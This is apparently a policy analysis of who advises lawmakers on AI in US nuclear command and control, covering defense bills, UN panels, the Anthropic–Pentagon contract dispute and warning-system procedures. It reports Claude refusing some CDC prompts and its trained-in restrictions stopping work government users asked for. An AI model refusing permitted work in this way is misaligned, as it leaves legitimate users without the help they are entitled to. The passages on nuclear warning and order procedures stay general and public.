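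News reports differ on who deserves credit for the draft's provision on human authority over lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), from an Arizona news service, credits Kelly, an Arizona senator, with adding it. The Arms Control Association credits that part of the draft mainly to Coons and Reed, with Kelly contributing. Both accounts can be true, but someone who had read only the first would look for the experts who informed the rule in Kelly's office rather than in Coons's or Reed's.

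Kelly then voted against the whole bill, as did Gillibrand and Slotkin. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The three senators' votes don't show that they disliked the AI provisions, because the bill also authorized about $1.15 trillion in spending and the development of two new theater-range nuclear weapons, and they could have objected to either.

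The Center's summary also suggests how easily specialists can miss developments in each other's fields. It lists more than a dozen provisions on nuclear weapons, down to an inventory of maintenance equipment for Minuteman missiles, but omits the ban on AI in launch decisions. The list is only a selection, and the Arms Control Association did report the ban. Still, a nuclear analyst who relied on the Center's summary would not have known there was an AI rule to comment on.

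Some expert advice reached the drafters through older laws. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress wrote mainly to coordinate federal research. Borrowing a definition saves time and keeps statutes consistent, but the people who wrote this one were working on a different problem, before the current generation of models existed.

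The commanders of the nuclear forces don't need to join a coalition to be heard, because Congress expects them to testify every year. Their public statements are also among the few sources that outside critics have. In July 2026 Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, spoke at an assembly of Nobel laureates in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. In his remarks, which the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted the current head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball warned that faster processing could endanger human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. His concern is reasonable, but the commander did not identify any program in the quoted sentence, and neither did General Cotton in his testimony a year earlier.

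### The House version and the launch ban

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) compare the drafts that the House and Senate committees approved in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The House draft would order the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year of the act becoming law. The update would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate draft sets out far more of the policy itself. The Arms Control Association likewise describes the House text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon.

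This deference affects who gets consulted. Outside experts can approach dozens of members of Congress and their staff if Congress writes the standard, but if the Pentagon writes it, they depend on officials who need not invite them. The president had also already ordered a faster rewrite of the same directive. By the time a one-year House deadline expired, the department would have been working under its own new version for months and would have little reason to reopen the text for outsiders.

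Field (2026), however, in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both the House and Senate bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of public disagreements over issues including the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. She finds the House more favorable to industry on innovation and purchasing, and the Senate sometimes more rigid. House members may have thought that detailed rules on AI would slow down companies they wanted to help, though Field does not say this.

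The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had been on the Senate calendar since June 15. In October the think tank Center for American Progress published its call for AI safeguards in the act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, went to the chairmen and senior minority members of both armed services committees. Both groups wrote after the committees had chosen their texts, when the remaining choice was largely between House and Senate provisions and it was late to propose a third option.

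On December 8 the House and Senate each released a version of the bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The nuclear launch ban was therefore not yet law. The June draft can't show whether it will be, since Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final text on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from what either committee approved. Until the operative text of the final act and the joint explanatory statement show otherwise, the ban is a proposal that one Senate committee approved. Negotiators use the joint statement to record which chamber's provision they kept and sometimes why, and the U.S. House of Representatives reserved a section for it in its December print.

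### Officials who advise officials

Congress has also created new bodies inside the Pentagon that could advise on nuclear AI. The 2026 act required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, the provision ARI says it helped shape. Its leaders are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and most other members are senior officials from the services and the department. They must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on how the department should evaluate and govern advanced AI, including safeguards to ensure that people still make decisions where appropriate.

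These members can get things done in the Pentagon, and the vice chairman brings a military view. But the act gives them no staff or budget. It requires only one meeting every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that they might meet three or four times before the report is due. The members could also pass the work to subordinates with less authority. At the end of June 2026, there was still no public sign that the committee existed, although the deadline for setting it up was April 1. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the plans in March. Such requests are one of the few ways people outside the department can influence what the committee studies.

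The same act set up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's "major" systems. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year within the department and be past research and testing. A program that merges warning data for the crews of a few nuclear command posts could make serious mistakes but might never reach 500 users, and it would then be exempt from the required assessments unless the department chose to include it. Basumallik and colleagues worry more generally that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

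One provision does require the Pentagon to work with industry and academia, on a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of its AI that covers threats such as tampered training data. Companies have obvious expertise in that subject. On the rules for autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked to be told what the department decided after the fact. Under earlier defense acts, the Pentagon must brief the armed services committees within 30 days of changing its directive and report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. The 2026 act added a requirement for written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives the directive's requirements.

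The Senate's 2027 draft would require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to make sure that AI-enabled systems perform as expected against an enemy that adapts. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the draft relies on an office that may not have enough staff to do the work. The committee was much firmer about outside evidence elsewhere in the draft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the draft would withhold travel money from a senior official until the department delivered an independent report on space-based missile interceptors. The committee could have used the same method to get an independent study of false alarms in AI warning software.

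The U.S. House of Representatives' December print would write the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law and modify the role of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied defense problems for the government since 1960. JASON members can hold security clearances, so they could examine warning data that most university researchers cannot see. Their usefulness to Congress depends on what the Pentagon asks them and whether it shares their answers.

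### The House of Lords inquiry

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a temporary committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Lisvane, formerly the most senior official of the House of Commons, chaired it, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces. The committee invited written evidence from anyone and questioned academics, lawyers, retired officers, campaigners, people from industry and the responsible minister. These witnesses came from a wider range of professions than Encode lists for its coalition, and they had to defend their views to members who knew the armed forces well.

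The committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, citing the weaknesses of current AI and the danger of escalation. This recommendation is much broader than the American launch ban. Read literally, it would rule out software that reroutes messages around a broken link, which participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meetings placed among the lower-risk uses. The inquiry was mainly about autonomous weapons, and only a small part of it covered nuclear command. More evidence from people who maintain nuclear communications might have led the committee to recommend a narrower ban, or to explain why it wanted such a broad one.

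The government replied in February 2024, repeating its promise that people under political authority would keep control of British nuclear weapons whatever AI the country used in its strategic systems. It did not adopt the wider ban. The promise allows AI in warning and planning, which the committee wanted to exclude. British governments are expected to reply in writing to such reports, so the disagreement is on the public record. In the United States, by contrast, an expert has no right to a reply when a Senate committee rejects their advice in a closed session.

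### The United Nations

More than a hundred states supported the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than forty abstained, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Supporters wanted the Assembly to recognize that AI could contribute to miscalculation or an accidental launch, and to insist on human control. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep people in control, but their promises concern decisions about using nuclear weapons and the actions critical to them, while the resolution covers the whole supporting system. Governments modernizing that system probably did not want the Assembly to treat AI throughout it as a danger.

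The vote was nearly the opposite of a Pentagon review as a form of consultation. Most of the states that voted yes have no nuclear weapons or warning officers, while several states that have both voted no. The majority had a strong claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable, but its vote is poor evidence of which uses of AI would raise that risk.

The United Nations also has two new scientific panels on related subjects. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, but limited its work to non-military matters. This limit made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it also keeps the UN's main group of AI scientists from assessing how models fail in weapons.

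The other panel studies the effects of nuclear war. The Assembly voted to create it in December 2024, over the opposition of Britain, France and Russia, with 21 members and a deadline in 2027. Its members are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from regional to global scale. Their findings could help legislators judge how important it is to avoid a mistaken launch, but the panel covers only what happens after the weapons explode. Neither panel is assigned to study whether AI makes a nuclear explosion more likely. The AI panel's members could explain how a model's errors might be linked, and the nuclear panel's members could explain the harm that acting on those errors would cause. The Assembly would have to approve a new mandate for a joint group to address both questions.

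### American and Chinese experts

Diplomats call official talks Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The participants have included former officials, retired officers and scholars. They can discuss a possible rule without committing a government to it, and then tell officials at home how the other side reacted. The US and Chinese governments also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear launches.

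That sequence is consistent with expert influence but doesn't prove it. Both governments may have agreed because they gave up little by making the promise, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. The case for expert influence would be stronger if officials described using a proposal from the talks. Officials are slow to give such accounts because of secrecy and caution, particularly on the Chinese side.

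In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), two authors give an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the countries could take toward agreeing which uses of AI in national security are acceptable. This format lets readers see where the two positions meet, whereas they would have to guess what an anonymous joint statement left out. But the paper has only two contributors, and Chinese experts who join such talks usually belong to institutions with close ties to the state. These experts could help an American legislator understand which rules Beijing might find believable. Learning about China's false-alarm rates, or how its officers respond to a warning on the screen, would require participants from the forces that run the warning system, and those officers are the least free to attend.

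## What do AI companies know, and what does relying on them cost?

A committee writing rules on nuclear AI will want to hear from the companies that build the models, because those companies hold much of the evidence privately. Developers know what material a model was trained on, and that can explain its failures. A model trained on decades of published essays about nuclear crises, but no operational records, may repeat the assumptions in those essays. Developers also run many tests whose results they don't publish, and they can compare versions of a model that the public never sees.

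AI companies know about new models before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic decided whom to brief and when.

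Companies also learn how their models fail in ordinary use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and when Anthropic found out, it worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal that is a nuisance in a public health office could, in a command post, do as much harm as a wrong answer.

Military secrecy can keep an AI company from learning how its model fails in military use. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Pentagon gives Claude. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores either, so it would have to ask the Pentagon about failures. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes models that run only in the cloud, alongside safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI says this lets it check for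 itself that nobody crosses its limits. How much a company knows about its model's failures in military use therefore depends on its contract.

### Do legislators have to rely on the companies?

The usual argument for caution has three premises: legislators writing rules on nuclear AI need facts about how models fail, only AI companies have those facts, and the companies stand to gain or lose from the rules. If all three are true, legislators need the companies' advice but can't rely on it alone.

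Some rules depend on few such facts. The launch ban in the Senate committee's draft doesn't depend on an error rate, because a person can oppose letting software launch a nuclear weapon no matter how accurate the software is. A rule on early warning requires someone to measure how often the model makes the same mistake on satellite and radar data. Congress could leave that measurement to the Pentagon by forbidding any use of the model until tests showed a low enough rate, but someone would still have to choose the rate and judge the tests.

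Researchers outside AI companies can find out some of the facts for themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download such a model, attack it, try it on unfamiliar data and examine its internal workings. The best open models are only some months behind the best closed models available to the public. A weakness found in an open model may well exist in closed models built by similar methods, although researchers would have to check. Open weights reveal less about training data, which developers often keep private even when they publish the model.

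The Pentagon can check much of what a company says about a model the Pentagon has received, because it does its own testing. Before it approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and the cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of people and of a baseline. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Congress can use them to check a company's claims only if the Pentagon shares the results.

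Neither source helps much with unreleased models, since outsiders have no weights to download and the Pentagon may have nothing to test. A statute meant to last ten years will mostly govern models that don't exist yet, and the companies have the best early view of them. Much missile-warning software, however, comes from traditional contractors such as Northrop Grumman, and there is no public model trained on similar data to compare it with. An AI company can't know by itself how a model behaves on real warning data, because the government has the data.

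AI companies have different interests in the rules. A firm that sells to the Pentagon gains from permissive rules, while a firm known for caution may gain from strict ones that make its rivals pay for precautions it already takes. A company with an interest in the outcome can still be right. The case for caution about the companies' advice is strongest for unreleased models, where that advice is hardest to replace or check. Mandatory disclosure and reporting could reduce dependence on the companies.

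### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress openly relied on industry when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other 13 members included a chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon Web Services, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all four companies were among the eight that agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. These agreements show what kind of market the commissioners' employers stood to gain, though they came five years after the commission finished and so are not evidence of a bargain.

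Critics saw a conflict of interest because Schmidt held shares in Google's parent company and invested in AI firms while leading a commission that urged the government to spend far more on AI. On nuclear weapons, this objection applies more to the commission's support for AI in early warning, which pointed toward possible sales, than to its recommendation that only human beings may authorize nuclear use. That rule cost the members' companies nothing, since none of them was selling systems to launch missiles. The conflict of interest doesn't make the early-warning advice wrong, and Austin Long, whose background is in nuclear analysis, also sees promise in AI for that purpose. But a legislator would have been wise to get a second opinion from a nuclear analyst like Long.

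The commission was also secretive at first. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit that sued for access, none of the commission's plenary or working group meetings in its first year was open to the public. The government asked the court to dismiss the claims for the commission's records, but the judge refused. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, 2019) held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to request existing documents.

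In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in June 2020 that a second law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, also applied to the commission. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explained that the commission would have to hold open meetings and publish its records without waiting for requests. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), and EPIC called the case a great success. The commission had published its final report that March, so the public could see the last nine months of its work but not the first year, when the members were deciding what to study.

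The commission's defenders have a reasonable case. Lawmakers from both parties and two cabinet secretaries chose the members, whose employers were publicly known. Congress wanted people who had built AI systems, and in 2018 few of them worked for the government. A commission without industry members would probably have asked the same companies for briefings, and their influence would have been harder to see. Open meetings also have a limit, because the audience may have no way to test the technical claims it hears.

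### A classifier that neither side could have built alone

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The two had already worked together for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

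Anthropic and the agency each lacked necessary knowledge that the other had. Anthropic had the model and its users' conversations but couldn't reliably tell a student's question about reactors from an early step toward a bomb. The agency's experts could, but much of what they know is secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this secrecy makes the risks hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

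The NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier for concerning AI conversations without giving up their secrets. The NNSA listed warning signs, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. The developers then tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, to protect the privacy of real users, and the agency checked whether the classifications were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports an accuracy of 96% and notes that the classifier could still flag innocent conversations. Anthropic said it had already deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic, with good early results.

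A test of about 300 prompts is too small to measure rare errors well. If half the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true rate of false flags could still be as high as 2%, or 20,000 in a million harmless conversations. The classifier also had nothing to do with nuclear command, and both partners wanted the same result. The project is still a useful model for warning software. Engineers could turn secret knowledge of how sensors fail into artificial test data, and warning officers could then check the verdicts.

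This cooperation was fragile. In March 2026, the NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. It did so because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over other uses of Claude.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense) Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all Pentagon contracts for AI services, which were to include the words "any lawful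 use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits partly as technical advice. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance. He wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also argued that dropping the limits would violate its values. A customer might accept the judgment about reliability and still ask why a supplier's values should bind the armed forces.

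One exchange between the Pentagon and Anthropic came close to the subject of nuclear command. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop a hypersonic missile attack on the United States. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft of its contract language allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a defense official, says the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January.

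Both sides later gave accounts in court. Michael declared that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, swore that Anthropic never wanted to approve operations. She said it had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" them. The blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reproduces that clause. Both accounts could be true if Michael was describing a remark at the meeting and Heck was describing the drafts. No one explains in either published version what a language model would do in the few minutes available for an interception, which a sensor engineer would probably have asked first.

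At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, which he made formal on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

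Other companies accepted the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", but kept its own safety software and said its contract locked in the current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this reading appears to be wrong. Google accepted "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about safeguards in its AI contracts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the rivals' limits differ in practice from those Anthropic wanted.

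### The government's case

The government's first argument is about who has the authority to decide how the military operates. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would obey the law but would not let suppliers set its rules of operation. Unlike Anthropic, the president and Congress answer to voters. If Congress has allowed a use of force, a company that forbids it by contract gains influence over a decision nobody elected it to make. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court.

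The government also made a technical argument. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and these have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon can test the version it has, but Anthropic decides how to train the next one, and the armed forces can't use an old model forever. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

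A raid on January 3 captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Someone at Anthropic afterward asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied the raid might have violated its terms. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Even so, a commander has reason to worry about a supplier that might object to an operation after it has begun. The Pentagon had also come to depend on Anthropic, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how alarmed its leaders were when they realized it.

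These worries would be greater in nuclear command, where a model trained to refuse some violent tasks might violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Someone who supports strict limits on nuclear AI can accept this argument and conclude that the limits belong in a statute. Albergotti cites a similar view from Lawfare, that Congress should set the terms that a defense secretary and a chief executive were negotiating.

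### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
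| Result | August 27, 2026: label unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's whole rationale. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but unrebutted evidence showed that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

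The appeals court read the broader wording of the 2018 law literally. Its majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, subversive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its limits.

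CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn the law into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a trade association, isn't neutral because it had backed Anthropic in court, but Henderson had the same worry. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

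### How good were the companies as advisers?

Amodei's warning about Claude's reliability deserves some weight because it put his company's sales at risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Companies tend to exaggerate what their products can do, but Amodei was pointing out a limit of his. Anthropic also cares about its reputation for safety, however, and the public account of the emails gives Amodei's conclusion without any error rates, so a legislator would want to see the tests before relying on it.

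Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Their silence could mean that their models were more reliable or that they left such judgments to the customer, so it isn't technical evidence either way. It also doesn't show that their engineers agreed, since employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A committee could learn more by asking several companies for results on the same task, and by talking to the people who ran the tests as well as the executives.

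Anthropic knew its model well, but the two limits it fought for were not designed for nuclear operations and would have made a poor nuclear rule. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably stop Claude from launching a missile on its own, but it would allow the model to merge warning data or recommend a strike to the president, which are the uses nuclear experts disagree about.

The dispute may also make companies less candid. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority answers that companies remain free to speak, because the label punished a refusal to sign, not an opinion. That distinction may hold in court, but company executives would be slow to rely on it. A company that found a fault in how its model handles warning data might now hesitate to suggest limits on the model's use.

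Congress has taken up some of the issues in dispute. Besides the launch ban and the provision on human authority over lethal force, the Senate's draft defense act would forbid using AI to track people in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects these provisions to the dispute. If they become law, they will bind the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model, and no supplier will need to claim a veto.

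### Officials and advocates have interests too

Industry can also influence the rules through officials who used to work in it. Senator Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon use AI in nuclear command if senior officials approved and told Congress. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes the anthropologist Roberto González, who asks what good such a law would do when the approving official could be Michael, a former Uber executive. Michael had also negotiated with Anthropic and written the memorandum against it. His background does not prove bias, and time in Silicon Valley may help an official see through a sales pitch. The objection would be stronger if an official still held shares in a supplier or hoped to work for one later.

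People in industry can answer that their critics also have interests. Encode, an advocacy group, overstated what Section 1638 achieved, and groups that want donations have reason to claim victories. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which argues for military restraint. Funders with strong views on AI may prefer to support researchers who share them, which could affect the advice Congress hears even if everyone involved is honest.

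The answer is fair, but advocates seldom control the evidence. If Encode exaggerates a model's failure rate, an engineer with access to the model can correct it. But a company can withhold that rate, as can the Pentagon office that runs the classified tests. Legislators therefore have most reason to worry about an adviser's interests when only that adviser can see the data. On nuclear warning, the adviser with sole access is more likely to be a military officer than an AI company.

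## What do nuclear commanders and operators know, and what can they miss?

The officers who run the American warning system see data that no AI company has. They also know how people use those data when they have only minutes to decide, which matters for any rule that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Much of this knowledge is secret, but Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, reconstructs its outline in *On the Precipice* (2026) from manuals, audits and declassified memos.

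### From the first alarm to the last lock

When satellites report a possible launch, officers hold a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, they assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details and prepare a response. In the last, they oversee the sending of orders. The lines connect the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command center. Everyone follows a script so that nobody forgets to pass on a fact, record a decision or complete a check. In the 1979 false alarm, the officers stopped at the assessment stage.

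Commanders have 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a missile from another continent, and may have only a few if it comes from a nearby submarine. Hays thinks AI could make the warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer conferences with more people. But the extra people would add little if everyone in the conference were relying on the same software to interpret the sensor data.

A separate set of checks applies to orders. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the biscuit. The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command put his decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message. They send it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they received in advance. Two people must confirm it independently, and no one knows enough to complete the critical steps alone.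 Most weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that keep a crew from arming them without authorization.

These checks establish that an order is genuine, but they can't establish whether the warning behind it was accurate. If faulty software convinced the president that an attack was under way, his order would pass every check, and the crews would have no reason to stop.

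Operators also know why some steps are slow. The engineers who designed the locks added delay to leave time for a last human check. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the command that detected attacks separate from the command that would respond to them, partly to reduce the risk of an automatic launch. A developer told to speed up the system might remove the delay as waste, or put detection and response on one platform because that is easier to maintain.

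### Old equipment and uncertified sensors

The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan. Their ages vary widely. Work on the first big missile-warning radars began in 1957, and the aircraft that would carry the president in a nuclear war is based on an early model of the Boeing 747. Many systems still use analog technology, which protects them from some cyberattacks. Weak points tend to appear where engineers connect old equipment to new digital parts. Participants with government experience at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop said much of this equipment was too outdated to run AI any time soon.

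Nuclear operators have worked with automation since the 1950s, when computers processed radar data and guided interceptors toward Soviet bombers. The early missile-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could pick out a missile's heat from the background without human help. A statute that banned "automated analysis" from nuclear warning would therefore outlaw methods that operators have used for half a century.

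A more pressing question is which sensors to trust. The main infrared warning satellites have passed a nuclear certification, meant to ensure that they work as intended even during an attack. The military is now adding many more satellites in other orbits, and some of them may feed data to the nuclear system without being certified. Hays suggests that an alarm from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president, and asks how much weight officers should give to poorer data from the others. Software that merges the two kinds of data has to give each some weight, so an operator would want to know who chose the weights and whether the display shows which satellites raised the alarm. The Pentagon keeps its certification rules secret, so members of Congress would have to ask about them in a closed session.

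### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Before he left the command in December 2025, General Cotton consistently said in public that he wanted AI to help people make decisions faster and better, with a person still deciding. In October 2024 he said that superiority in AI would help combine conventional and nuclear forces more effectively, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In his statement to the Senate the following March, he asked for data scientists and computing platforms, and spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

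Read literally, the word "informing" extends this promise beyond a launch ban to warning and analysis. But the promise doesn't specify what the human must be able to see or refuse.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued to push for AI. In March 2026 he told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The same month he called AI and machine learning integral to the command's mission, the statement that Daryl Kimball later criticized. At the command's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha, covered by Salem in *STRATCOM*, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside the replacement of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

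Within a year, the command went from speaking of a gap it hoped to bridge to calling AI integral. The new wording may reflect real change in the nuclear system. It may also reflect the use of AI in planning offices and conventional operations, since the command's mission is broader than nuclear warning and launch. A committee could find out by asking Correll for a list of programs and the human decision each one informs.

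### Shanahan's warning about belief

Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but also one that governments understand well and can ban fairly easily. He worries more about software outside the nuclear system that changes what its commanders believe.

In a hypothetical crisis, an image-recognition program labels some trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst accepts most of the labels and uses a language model to shorten the report, which removes a sentence expressing doubt. A briefer then tells Strategic Command that the adversary is dispersing its missiles. An hour later, a satellite alarm seems to confirm what everyone already thinks. A person reviewed every step, and no AI entered the nuclear system. Yet the false report had raised officers' estimate of the chance of attack before the alarm sounded. In the earlier arithmetic, a rise of that kind increased the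 chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 50%.

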